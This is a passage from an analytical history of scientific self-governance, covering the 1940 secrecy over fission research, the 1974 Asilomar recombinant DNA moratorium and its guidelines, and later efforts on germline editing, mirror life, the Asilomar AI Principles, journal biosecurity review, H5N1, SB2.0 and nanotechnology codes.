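| Discovery of plutonium | From December 1940 | Withheld until after the war |

Withholding Turner's paper didn't stop others from having the same idea. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new element usable as an explosive. He wrongly thought the element would be neptunium rather than plutonium, but his strategy was essentially the same as Turner's.

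### Did secrecy steer Germany away from graphite?

The best argument that secrecy mattered is that it kept Fermi's measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons from the Germans. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen reported a figure that was much too high. The Germans dropped carbon as a moderator and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it. Weart thinks the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published his figure, because the Germans would have had reason to doubt their own.

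Other countries' choices give this some support. French physicists had also settled on heavy water, the British followed them, and Soviet physicists did not at first take carbon seriously. Evidently the promise of graphite wasn't obvious to capable people who hadn't seen the American measurement. Secrecy therefore also kept useful information from America's friends. And since the French and British preferred heavy water without relying on Bothe, the Germans might have done the same even if he had measured carbon correctly.

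Physicists in Germany could also have corrected Bothe's mistake on their own. Commercial graphite contains traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a tiny amount ruins a measurement. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out such impurities in 1941. German army officials seem to have stayed with heavy water partly because they expected that getting it from a plant in occupied Norway would cost less than purifying graphite on a large scale. If so, they would have learned from Fermi's figure that graphite could work, but not that it was worth the money.

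Mark Walker's 1989 history of the German project gives more weight to decisions about resources. Walker argues that by early 1942 German scientists and officials had concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, so the project stayed small. If he is right, a better moderator would have brought Germany closer to a reactor, but it still would have lacked the factories needed for a weapon. Several physicists and at least one other historian dispute his interpretation. Some of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, published in Physics Today, recounts that Allied intelligence held ten German physicists there for six months in 1945 and secretly recorded them. Their conversations after Hiroshima showed that they understood surprisingly little about how a bomb would work. Whether the Germans lacked the will to build a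 bomb or the understanding, graphite wasn't their only obstacle.

Even without secrecy, Hitler would have had a bomb only if German physicists had trusted an American figure over Bothe's, the army had paid for pure graphite, a reactor had worked early enough to produce plutonium, and Germany had built the rest of a weapons industry under Allied bombing. If each of these steps had an even chance given the ones before it, which seems generous for the last, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16. Ord (2022) cautions that a process like the bomb's development involves a good deal of chance and might not turn out the same way twice. Nobody can therefore rule out the outcome that Weart had in mind.

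Grace reached a similar conclusion about Szilard's efforts as a whole. MIRI reports her view that they probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone, but may not have made much difference, because Germany ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems right for graphite too. The physicists kept an important number from a rival that had got it wrong, and doing so barely hindered their own project, but there is little evidence that it affected the war.

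### The missing papers

Secrecy could also reveal that research was under way. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library for reactions to this discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on it in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

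His letter probably wasn't decisive, since Soviet spies had already obtained British plans for a bomb, but he had guessed correctly without their help. Szilard had told Joliot of a similar clue in April 1940: reports that Germany was blocking publications on uranium and working on it in secret. Breit's committee reduced the problem a little by releasing papers it considered harmless. To hide the silence completely, it would have needed well-known physicists to keep publishing plausible papers on fission, using either real results or false ones.

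### What changed between 1939 and 1940

The war is the most obvious difference. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing what remained of the French army. Scientists in Britain and France had stopped publishing once war broke out, without needing a committee like Breit's. This suggests that the war was the main reason scientists withheld their research, and that the Americans needed more organisation because they were not yet fighting.

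The organisers' agreement was also easier to reach in 1940. In 1939 a single team in Paris was able to ruin the plan. By June 1940 the French and British had already stopped publishing on fission, so Breit needed only the cooperation of American journals. He could also approach them as chairman of an Academy committee, while in 1939 Joliot had heard mainly from Szilard and Weisskopf. Editors would now send papers to someone who could recognise a dangerous result, so the plan no longer relied on the judgment of physicists who had never heard of the problem, as McMillan and Abelson apparently hadn't.

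Better protection for authors doesn't explain the change. Breit offered to preserve the original date of each paper, but Weisskopf's plan of March 1939 had offered much the same thing. Fear of regulation doesn't explain it either. The physicists were asking the government to act, and officials told them to do it themselves, so there was no "shadow of hierarchy" (the threat of government intervention if self-governance fails) in either year.

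### From voluntary censorship to the law of 1946

Government control came gradually. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein says that physicists first censored themselves individually, and then the journals took over the censorship. Government secrecy under civilian scientists followed after a new defence research agency took over the Briggs committee in 1940. Military secrecy came in 1942, when the army took charge of building the bomb. Wellerstein considers Szilard's campaign more important than Szilard's patent or the letter to Roosevelt, because it led physicists to create their first serious system for reviewing publications on security grounds, and the wartime project absorbed that system.

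The scientists who set up the secrecy had expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, though the War Department objected. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* places them among many physicists who opposed keeping the field closed, including former bomb scientists who said there was no secret to keep. Szilard and Teller also later argued for open publication.

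In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret" because the restriction applied from the moment anyone produced it, even a scientist with no government connection. Authors under Breit's plan had agreed to wait and could expect to see their papers in print eventually, whereas the Act kept information secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. Disclosing it before then could be a crime.

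## What did the Asilomar moratorium and conference achieve?

Molecular biologists put off two kinds of experiment for about seven months in 1974 and 1975, then agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the rules into detailed guidelines for the scientists it funded. No known accident followed, but later evidence suggested the danger had been small, so it is hard to credit the rules with preventing accidents.

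### The feared accident

Biologists make recombinant DNA with the help of restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated an especially useful one, EcoRI. It leaves "sticky" ends that pair with the ends of any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. A researcher can join a toad gene, for example, to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy) and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the toad gene too.

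In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned a more worrying experiment with older and clumsier methods. He wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus, to see whether it could carry foreign genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, wanted to know whether the hybrid would also multiply in *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a history by the former NIH director Fredrickson (1991), Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object.

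For an accident to occur, a laboratory worker would first have had to swallow or inhale the bacteria, which was easy to imagine when people still sucked cultures into pipettes through a cotton plug. The bacteria, or gut bacteria that picked up their DNA, would then have had to survive, spread to other people and deliver working tumour genes to human cells. Nobody could estimate how likely any of these steps was. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which biologists generally believed could not live outside a laboratory, but some worried that it might pass its DNA to hardier strains before dying.

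Some evidence about the virus itself was reassuring. Early batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40, because manufacturers grew the poliovirus in monkey kidney cells. In January 1973, at an earlier Asilomar meeting that Berg had organised, scientists reviewed what they knew about several million people who had received the vaccine and found no sign of a change in cancer rates. Berg had already postponed the *E. coli* part of his experiment in autumn 1971.

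### From a half-hour discussion to a moratorium

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Boyer reported joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Someone remarked that researchers could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs set aside half an hour on the last morning, when many participants had left. Those who remained voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences.

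Singer and Söll then consulted everyone who had attended and found strong support for sending a letter, but only a slim majority for publishing it in *Science* (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). In an archived version, Singer and Soll (1973) call certain hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". In the published text, they were more cautious and acknowledged that nobody had yet established a hazard.

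The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Some others thought a moratorium would infringe on scientists' right to choose their own research. The group had no real precedent for a moratorium in a new field. Peterson considers the physicists' secrecy of 1940 the closest.

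Eleven scientists signed the resulting letter, including Boyer, his collaborator Stanley Cohen, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they didn't already have, or combinations of resistance that didn't exist in nature.
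- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

Berg's group asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" plans to join animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. This third category covered many more experiments than the first two, and the group couldn't agree that all of them were dangerous. The moratorium therefore didn't cover all recombinant DNA research, though later accounts often describe it that way. In the same letter, the group requested an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting early in 1975.

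### Did scientists observe the moratorium?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Sundaram writes that scientists kept to it as far as anyone can know, which is a better wording because nobody inspected laboratories.

Some evidence does suggest that the moratorium was observed. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent colleagues around the world a 16-page memorandum promising to stop Type 1 experiments he had already begun. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments on the list. One company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a notice with a shipment to Singer's laboratory, stating that customers were not to use the enzymes for the deferred experiments, though it had no way of checking what customers did.

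Academic scientists also had little to gain from cheating. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would get no credit without publishing it, which would reveal the breach. Waiting required little sacrifice, because the organisers had promised a meeting within months. A company, by contrast, can profit from a result without publishing it.

### The conference

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned the participants at the start that if they couldn't reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

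The participants struggled to agree. Specialists in plasmids, viruses and animal cells suspected that outsiders would restrict their research. When a working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate set of rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had little experience. Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the group's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

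Berg later recalled that the debate changed when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match, which gave the scientists an alternative to allowing everything or banning everything. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

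On the third evening, lawyers explained what might happen if the scientists failed to agree. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how injured people could sue and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish what they had started. The shadow of hierarchy, meaning the threat of government intervention if self-governance fails, evidently influenced them, though it had been absent from the fission case.

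The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. The next morning Brenner forced a vote on whether research should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority voted that it should. Around noon, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and about four or five people voted against it.

Boyer probably wasn't one of the opponents, although Loke lists him among them, along with Watson and Cohen. Fredrickson names Watson, Cohen, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, who account for all the raised hands that witnesses counted. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) mentions only Watson and Lederberg as warning against regulation. Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law, while Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its final wording.

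### Matching experiments to containment

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before. A "vector" is the plasmid or virus that carries the new DNA, and the "host" is the cell that copies it.

| Level | Expected danger | Laboratory precautions | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
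| Low | New kind of organism, but probably no more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
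| High | Possibly severe disease or disruption | Airlocks, showers, protective clothing, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested and unable to grow outside the laboratory |

Under the Asilomar recommendations, a biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of mouse DNA in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host and vector, because the organisers thought DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Those conditions applied until the biologist knew exactly what the pieces contained. If a piece proved harmless, the biologist could use an ordinary vector in the same laboratory, or move to a low-risk laboratory once safer hosts and vectors were available.

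Biologists could work with frog DNA in a low-risk laboratory from the beginning, provided they used the safest host and vector available. The organisers deferred experiments that copied toxin genes because they considered the work too dangerous for any existing facility. They also deferred work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and experiments using more than 10 litres of culture to make potentially harmful products.

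NIH's 1976 guidelines kept this approach but rated the laboratory and the organism separately. Laboratory ratings ranged from P1, which required standard practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers. Ratings for bacteria ranged from EK1, for the ordinary K-12 strain, to EK3. EK2 required altered bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required scientists to confirm the safety of these bacteria by feeding them to animals.

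A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria. If a worker spilled a tenth of a millilitre of a weakened EK2 strain, about one bacterium would survive, but if 10 litres escaped, about 100,000 would. Weakened bacteria therefore made small spills much safer, but labs still needed secure buildings and limits on volume.

### From the guidelines to their relaxation

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. Turning it into guidelines took another 16 months. Many biologists thought the committee's draft from the summer of 1975 was too lax. Berg and others objected, 48 biologists signed a joint protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December. Many of these scientists demanded stricter rules for themselves, unlike the two firms in the earlier example, each of which wanted the other to be the cautious one. They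 may have been worried about public confidence as well as safety, since newspapers were covering the dispute.

NIH had no legal authority to regulate research, and its guidelines applied only to its own employees and the people it funded. It could withhold grants, which was a strong penalty for university biologists, but it relied on committees at the researchers' own institutions to monitor compliance. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, later extended the guidelines' reach by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve recombinant DNA products only if their developers had followed them.

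Asilomar is a mixed case of self-governance. Scientists started the moratorium and wrote the first rules, but a government agency paid for most of the conference and then supplied the penalty for breaking the rules. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Some cities did pass laws. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and adopted an ordinance with extra containment requirements, and other cities passed ordinances too. The National Library of Medicine incorrectly says that no state or local proposals became law.

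Scientists held further workshops on the risks in 1977 and 1978. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, they concluded that the possible conversion of K-12 into a dangerous gut bacterium was not a serious hazard. NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978 and later moved more types of experiment into lower risk categories. Peterson reports no incidents of material escaping from laboratories after research resumed under the guidelines.

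If the danger was as small as the workshops suggested, the biologists spent time and money on precautions they didn't need. Berg's laboratory alone needed tens of thousands of dollars in modifications. Watson, quoted in Distillations, a history of science magazine, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". But in 1974 the scientists didn't yet know what they would learn by 1978. They deliberately made the rules strict at first and easy to revise, and later revised them, whereas Congress made the secrecy over fission much stricter after the war.

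### Who was left out?

In slides for a talk published by NIH (2022), Baltimore called the conference "a landmark in social responsibility of scientists". Critics object that the organisers, who left biological weapons and gene therapy off the agenda, took a narrow view of that responsibility. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by Sundaram, argued that the organisers had defined the issue as a technical problem with a technical solution and excluded the purposes of the research.

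The organisers also chose who would attend. Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who belonged to the activist group Science for the People, was invited but couldn't come. He suggested a younger member, whom the organisers turned down because they wanted senior scientists rather than representatives of organisations. Beckwith and others wrote an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. Participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed it.

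Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that this arrangement has a lasting problem, because the public and its representatives can only react when the people developing a technology decide which risks deserve attention. Loke likewise considers avoiding outside regulation a large motive for the conference, and the scientists' response to the lawyers supports that. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Berg's group asked a federal agency for guidelines in 1974, before Congress had taken much interest. The scientists seem to have wanted government involvement, but from the agency that funded and understood them.

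Blue and Hogan report Berg's reply that the conference succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could address. This is persuasive for laboratory accidents. The participants barely managed to agree on containment in three and a half days, and would probably have failed if they also had to settle the ethics of altering human beings. But the reply only justifies the agenda of one meeting, and doesn't explain why nobody outside the field helped decide whether the research should resume.

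NIH later partly corrected this. Fredrickson, who became its director in July 1975, brought ethicists, students, a judge and a consumer advocate into the process and invited public comment. From 1979, non-scientists made up a third of the main advisory committee. The question of weapons is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union was secretly running a biological weapons programme at the time and was unlikely to stop it over a resolution at Asilomar.

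Many of the original organisers met at Asilomar again in 2000, along with philosophers, lawyers and officials. Blue and Hogan report that the organisers no longer thought the 1975 model appropriate. Opinion about biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and many scientists now had commercial interests that made it harder to trust them to govern themselves.

### Germline editing and mirror life

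Scientists have nevertheless tried similar measures since, including a pause in research on H5N1 bird flu. In 2015 Berg helped organise a meeting on germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. Participants strongly discouraged anyone from using it to produce children while its risks and ethics were under discussion. An international summit that December concluded that doing so would be irresponsible without broad public agreement and better evidence of safety.

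In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The need to publish probably discouraged scientists from breaking the moratorium in 1974, but it didn't discourage He, who revealed his experiment himself. In 1974 a few dozen well-known biologists could also speak for most of the people able to do the experiments, whereas He worked in a much larger field with tools that many laboratories could use.

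Scientists acted much earlier on mirror life. A mirror bacterium would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, and immune systems that recognise molecules by their shape might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. Some had been working towards mirror cells, and the group thought making one was at least a decade away. Scientists continued the discussion at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June.

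The mirror life proposal has no end date, unlike the 1974 moratorium, and the scientists behind it don't think weakened organisms would be an adequate safeguard. It restricts little research for now, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium and the scientists did not ask chemists to stop making mirror-image molecules for medicine. The proposal will be harder to uphold if a laboratory gets close to making a mirror bacterium.

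### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers, entrepreneurs and others to the same conference centre. They produced 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues, which thousands of people have since signed. Blue and Hogan consider many of them vague. One principle, for example, is that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", but it doesn't specify how much care would be enough.

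The biologists also started with a general idea, that containment should match the risk, but they then specified which kind of laboratory work with mouse DNA required and which experiments nobody should do. The AI principles had no equivalent of the four containment levels, so a company could sign them without knowing what it had to change, and outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken them.

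The biologists stopped some of their experiments in 1974, before they met, so they had to agree on rules if they wanted to resume them. No AI company had paused anything before the 2017 meeting, so none had to wait for its outcome. The institute did not call for a pause until March 2023, six years after the principles, when it proposed a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems.

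## What came of efforts by journals, synthetic biologists and nanotechnology firms?

Three later efforts achieved much less than the secrecy of 1940 or the moratorium of 1974. In 2003 the editors of leading science journals agreed to reject papers that would do more harm than good, but they rejected almost none. In 2006 synthetic biologists dropped a plan to boycott DNA suppliers that didn't check their orders. Nanotechnology companies began writing safety codes in 2004, but few other companies adopted them. Loke attributes the synthetic biologists' failure to a lack of gatekeepers, and the nanotechnology companies' failure to low salience, meaning that the danger didn't seem vivid or close.

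### Security review at the journals

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. Officials began to worry that biologists were publishing results a terrorist could use. Ronald Atlas, the president of the American Society for Microbiology, asked the National Academy of Sciences to hold a workshop for scientists and officials in January 2003. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that officials there encouraged the scientists to draw up their own scheme. The microbiologist Eckard Wimmer said the scientists had been warned that the government might otherwise "put the screws on".

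The next month, more than 20 publishers, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, announced the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). They accepted that an editor might sometimes find that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits to society. They agreed that the authors should then change the paper, or the journal shouldn't publish it. The signatories left each journal to design its own review, and conceded that scientists also share results at seminars, at meetings and online.

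Campbell (2005), the editor of *Nature*, described his journals' procedure to a US government advisory board. An editor worried about a paper told a monitoring group of senior editors. The journal could consult outside experts in confidence, and it told the authors if security advice had influenced the decision. It had no system for alerting anyone else to a rejected paper, because confidentiality towards the authors normally came first. The authors could therefore send the paper to another journal whose editors didn't know about the problem. Gregory Breit's committee had avoided this problem in 1940 by having every American journal send its fission papers to the same people.

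The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes much of the research on dangerous microbes, has a more thorough system. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study*, software searches manuscripts for worrying phrases and the names of pathogens and toxins on a federal list. Staff also check manuscripts against a set of questions, and the society's own experts make the final evaluation.

These reviews changed very little. Hagmann reports that the society's 11 journals received 14,000 submissions in 2001 and 2002, of which two caused concern, and both were published with minor changes. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* flagged 20 papers in about two months and published all of them unaltered. Years later, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors still almost always chose full publication, usually after asking the authors for more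 detail on safety measures. In a rare exception in 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new botulinum toxin after the authors agreed to leave out its genetic sequence.

Such low numbers don't show whether the reviews worked. Dangerous papers may be rare, and some authors may have removed sensitive details before submitting, but reviewers could also have missed dangers. Outsiders had little way to tell. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the organisations which adopted such reviews said little publicly about how they carried them out.

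Most journals had no written policy on dual-use papers. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed 400 life science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, only 7.7 percent of those, or 12 journals, had one. One editor had handled such papers without ever having heard the term "dual use". This low share somewhat overstates the weakness of the system, since the most striking results tend to go to famous journals, which did have policies.

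Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before journal review, have since given authors another way to make their work public without going through journal editors. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68 percent of servers screened papers in some way before making them public.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each group had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. The editors saw the potential for misuse and consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the government board that Campbell had addressed. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, in December the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only without the details needed to repeat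 the experiments.

This compromise broke down over who could see the missing details. Researchers watching for dangerous strains in birds might have a good reason to ask for them, so someone would have to judge each request. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that no authority was able and willing to do this, partly because one of the laboratories was outside the United States. American policy since 1985 had also recognised only two options for such research, open publication or classification. Breit's plan had also included restricted circulation, but in 1940 few physicists needed to see a fission paper, and most of them knew one another.

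In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and recommended publishing them. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

The researchers' own pause went better. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop for 60 days any research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily in mammals. They also promised not to experiment with the live viruses they had already made. They extended the pause several times and ended it after a year. By then, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, three leading researchers had argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close.

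No signatory is known to have broken the agreement. Joining required little sacrifice, since the pause was supposed to last only two months and rivals in the small field stopped at the same time. But it covered only new experiments, not whether the journals should publish the existing results. The researchers also decided for themselves when to resume. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for similar research until December 2017.

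### Synthetic biologists and the SB2.0 conference

Synthetic biologists planned to go further than the journals by adopting rules for a whole field. Jay Keasling of Berkeley and Drew Endy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set aside for this the third day of SB2.0, the field's second international conference, in Berkeley in May 2006. Keasling and Endy's *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity and Biosafety* invited participants to "debate, vote and launch community initiatives". Stephen Maurer, whose theory of anchor firms came up earlier, is a leading historian of this episode and also took part in it. He and two colleagues drafted the proposals after interviews with more than two dozen synthetic biologists.

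The boldest proposal was for members to boycott any company making genes to order that hadn't adopted the industry's best screening methods by 1 January 2007. A survey by *New Scientist* had found that only five of twelve suppliers checked their orders systematically. The table compares Maurer's proposals (OpenWetWare, *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity resolutions*, 2006) with the draft declaration that followed the conference (OpenWetWare, *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology*, 2006).

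| Proposed in April 2006 | In the draft declaration of 29 May 2006 |
|---|---|
| Boycott of suppliers that don't screen by 1 January 2007 | Encouragement to avoid such suppliers, with no deadline |
| Better watch-lists and software before the next conference | An open working group to develop free software, with a report due by the next conference |
| Confidential hotline for advice on worrying experiments | Left out |
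| Duty to investigate and report dangerous behaviour | Left out |
| Clearinghouse for tracking safety and security problems | Left out |
| Agreed priorities for safety research | General support for further discussion |

The organisers planned to ask participants afterwards whether they wanted to sign the declaration, which would have committed signatories to little. The Kurzweil Library's *Synthetic biologists reject controversial guidelines* (2006) summarised the outcome as a decision against a code of conduct. That is correct, but it omits how much of the first two proposals survived in weaker form. Five years later, Maurer still called the field's security agenda "stalled" in the subtitle of *End of the Beginning or Beginning of the End?* (2011).

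One explanation is outside opposition. Two days before the conference, ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006) announced that 38 organisations (35 in some reports) had signed an open letter against the proposals. Signatories included environmental groups, trade unionists and scientists. Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK said scientists creating new life forms couldn't "act as judge and jury". In the letter, which GMWatch reprinted, the groups argued that Asilomar had delayed proper regulation and shut out social and economic questions, and that SB2.0 was about to do the same. They wanted the synthetic biologists to withdraw the proposals and submit to public oversight. BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, reported that the scientists had "yielded to public pressure".

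This is only part of the explanation, because synthetic biologists had already raised serious objections of their own at a meeting at MIT in April. Natalie Kuldell asked who spoke for the community and how it would enforce its decisions. John Cumbers wanted a way to test compliance. Others pointed out that the draft had no procedure for disputes and that some kinds of order would escape screening. Maurer replied that nobody needed to invent best practices, because members could find out what checks most of the industry already made by asking. The aim, he said, was to stop a few companies from gaining an advantage by skipping those checks.

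His reply dealt with the vagueness but not with a question from the ethicist Laurie Zoloth, who asked what share of orders came from synthetic biologists. Suppose a supplier makes 50 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales, and a boycott costs it 5 percent of its sales. It loses profit equal to 2.5 percent of its original revenue, so it will give in only if screening costs less than that. A small group of academic customers might not have cost suppliers enough profit to make them give in, even if all of them had kept to the boycott. Large pharmaceutical companies, which later pressed DNA suppliers to screen, had far more buying power.

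### The Mutations Database Initiative

An earlier group of biologists failed to reach a decision even though no outsiders were campaigning against them. Between 1999 and 2001, about 100 academic biologists in the Mutations Database Initiative tried to trade their data on human mutations for corporate support of a worldwide database. They obtained an offer of $2.3 million but deadlocked over how to respond. The group needed the same kind of collective decision that self-governance requires, although its effort doesn't count as self-governance here because it wasn't meant to reduce a danger.

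Maurer's *Inside the Anticommons* (2006) attributes the deadlock to most members not having time to understand the offer well enough to decide. Supporters tried to make the facts easier to obtain, while opponents made claims that others couldn't easily check, which gave everyone more to read.

A member who neglects the reading may be acting sensibly. If the right decision is worth $1,000 to a biologist with a 1 in 20 chance of casting the deciding vote, studying the offer is worth at most $50 of their time. An opponent can therefore block a decision without persuading anybody, by making the question take a whole day to study. The group later became the Human Genome Variation Society and kept cataloguing databases, so the biologists could still work together when they didn't have to settle a contract.

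### Nanotechnology codes

Nanotechnology companies make particles and structures up to about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A substance can behave differently at this scale, and people may inhale or absorb particles of a material that would be harmless in larger pieces. In July 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing them as far as possible until more was known.

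The German chemical company BASF published a code of conduct for its own nanotechnology work that year. In the United States, the chemical company DuPont joined the campaign group Environmental Defense in 2005 to write a method that any company could use, and they published it as the Nano Risk Framework in June 2007. A company following it would:

1. describe the material and its intended use
2. gather data on its properties, hazards and likely exposure, from manufacture to disposal
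3. evaluate the risks
4. identify ways to manage them
5. decide whether and how to proceed, and record the reasons
6. review the decision as new information arrived

Under the framework, companies were to fill gaps in the data with reasonable worst-case assumptions, which gave them a reason to do the missing tests. DuPont tried the framework on three materials, and it evidently affected the company's decision about one of them, a powder of tiny iron particles for cleaning polluted groundwater. DuPont decided not to use the powder on its own sites until it knew more about what the particles turned into.

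DuPont made the framework compulsory for its own products but could not impose it on competitors. Trade unions and environmental groups, including ETC Group, had rejected a draft in April 2007 because they wanted binding regulation. The International Organization for Standardization later based a technical report on the framework, but such reports only offer guidance.

In Britain, the Royal Society, a nanotechnology trade association and the fund manager Insight Investment started work on a Responsible Nano Code in 2006. They published seven principles in 2008, including ones on worker safety, openness and the responsibilities of company boards. The European Commission also recommended a code for nanotechnology research that year, but that was a government initiative.

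Nobody kept a reliable count of the companies that followed these codes, but two government schemes give indirect evidence of how willing companies were. Britain's environment department asked companies from 2006 to 2008 to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made, and received about a dozen reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency started a similar scheme in 2008. About 30 companies took part in its first year, and only four agreed to help develop new safety data. The agency estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale went unreported. Companies that wouldn't send in existing information were unlikely to follow a six-step risk assessment unprompted, since that is harder.

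### Gatekeepers, salience and rival explanations

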